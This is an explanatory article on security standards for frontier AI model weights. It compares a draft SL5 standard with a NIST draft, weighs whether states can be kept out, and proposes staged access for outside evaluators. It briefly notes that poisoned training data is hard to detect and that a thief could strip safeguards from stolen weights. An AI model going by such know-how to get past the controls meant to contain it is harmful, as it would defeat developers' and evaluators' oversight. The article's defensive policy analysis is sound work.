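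A developer can choose different levels of security for weights and ideas, but it can't neglect the weights, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. The overlay fills in some of the blanks the catalog leaves for each organization and adds guidance for AI, so a company that already uses the catalog can see what SL5 would change.

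For example, the catalog tells an organization to choose which privileged commands two people must approve. The draft applies this control to operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearances. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone.

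The draft's main rules on access and integrity go well beyond current practice:

- **Code near the weights.** Nobody can write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. All code has to be tested and signed first, and the accelerators check the signatures themselves, so a compromised host machine can't add its own program.
- **Code elsewhere.** Experiments that AI models write can run without full human review, but only on confined machines outside the enclaves.
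- **Keys.** Each accelerator stores its keys in a secure component that the host machine can't read.
- **People.** At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected areas at all times. The company screens staff again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their clearance.
- **Incoming data.** Everything from outside waits in a separate area until software has checked it for poisoned or malicious content. People review what the software flags.

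Version 0.1 of the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. Chipmakers have to include security features before they finalize a design, so a developer can't order them at the last minute. A company that adopted every rule in the draft would still need most of the controls in existing government standards.

The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. SL5 could therefore arrive too late, and the SL5 Task Force's project overview, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says this is likely if developers continue on their present course. A staff profile published by MATS, a research program, says the team is now building mock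 SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

Thiergart and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and some American states restrict how closely an employer can monitor them. No known method reliably detects malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether letting a company certify its own buildings, as the draft does, provides meaningful assurance.

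OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, and their input should make its rules more practical. The draft says that contributors don't necessarily endorse it, so their involvement isn't evidence that either company will adopt it.

### What NIST recommends

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST covers similar machines but asks for much less.

| Subject | Draft SL5 standard | NIST draft |
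|---|---|---|
| Main attackers | The most capable states | Criminals, corporate spies, states and insiders, without separate levels |
| Outside connections | None | A closely monitored AI gateway for customers |
| Human approval | Two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models | A person's final approval for critical actions |
| Outbound data | A fixed cap enforced by hardware | Rate limits as an option for some high-security centers |
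| Buildings and staff | Detailed requirements | Left to a separate project |

Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, under which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. They combine this with security chips and confidential computing to protect the machines. They also want operators to monitor compliance continuously, because a yearly audit can't keep up with models and data that change every day.

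Their draft covers one integrity problem that does not involve attackers. A faulty chip can silently produce wrong results, which may end up in a model's weights. A signature on those weights would still verify, so it would not reveal the error. The draft suggests checking results in software, screening chips and repeating some computations on other hardware.

A large developer would probably need both documents. A network with no outside connections can't serve customers, so any model the developer sells has to run on other machines, closer to those in NIST's draft. If the developer sells the same model that it protects at SL5, a state can attack the less secure copy.

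### Whether a state can be kept out for years

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the most capable attackers could be stopped. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Supporters of prevention argue that nobody has yet made a full effort. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States can protect its most important models from other states if it needs to. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for protecting weights in hardware because many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted model widely.

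Even a temporary defense has value. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a rival could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power, so stolen weights would save it much less.

Doubters cite past breaches. RAND lists severe ones at American intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear program, and notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. In 2024 it also considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. A defense has to work for as long as the model matters, and one with a 90% chance of holding each year has only a 59% chance of holding for five years.

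On this view, a developer should assume its model will eventually be stolen and spend more on limiting the harm. It could use the model to find and fix software flaws before a thief can exploit them, help strengthen defenses against biological weapons, or avoid training the most dangerous abilities into the model. RAND left such planning out of its study but called it important.

These measures take time, which is an argument for prevention even if it eventually fails. The doubters' case is strongest against expensive SL5 projects that a state might still defeat, and much weaker against SL3, because developers have to deal with criminals and disgruntled employees anyway, and both are easier to stop than a state.

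### Letting evaluators in

Tighter security can also keep out the people who check a developer's claims. If these outsiders are the first to lose access, the developer becomes the only judge of its own models. Evaluators argue that ordinary customer access shows how a model behaves with its filters on, but not what it can do without them or how it works internally. METR needed unpublished material to conclude that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported one of its risk claims.

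Security teams object that every evaluator adds accounts, laptops and employees for an attacker to target. RAND lists vendors with access to information as one way attackers could reach the model weights, and at Security Level 3 (SL3) it expects suppliers' security to match the developer's own. Few small evaluators could afford to meet that standard. Anthropic's problems in 2026 with contractors' keys and badly configured test environments show that the risk arises in practice.

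Granting access in stages could meet much of both demands. The table shows one possible arrangement, based partly on the draft SL5 standard's rules for visitors and code.

| Stage | What evaluators can study | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of the public model | Behavior with filters on | Individual keys, usage limits and logs |
| Remote use of a less restricted model | Dangerous abilities | A test environment connected only to the model; keys that expire after the test |
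| Supervised work on site | Internal workings and complete records | An escort, code signed before it runs, and checks on results before they leave |

At the last stage, evaluators could examine the weights without holding a copy. Thiergart and colleagues already allow visitors into protected areas if someone with the highest clearance stays with them. The ban on interactive coding would be a bigger obstacle, because researchers often decide on their next test after seeing the last result. If each new program took two days to approve, reviewers would have time for only three in a six-day review like the one at OpenAI in August.

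Supervision also gives the developer power over its evaluators, since it could refuse an awkward test by calling it a security risk. To prevent this, the developer could agree to explain each refusal in writing, and the evaluators could publish the number of tests it refused.
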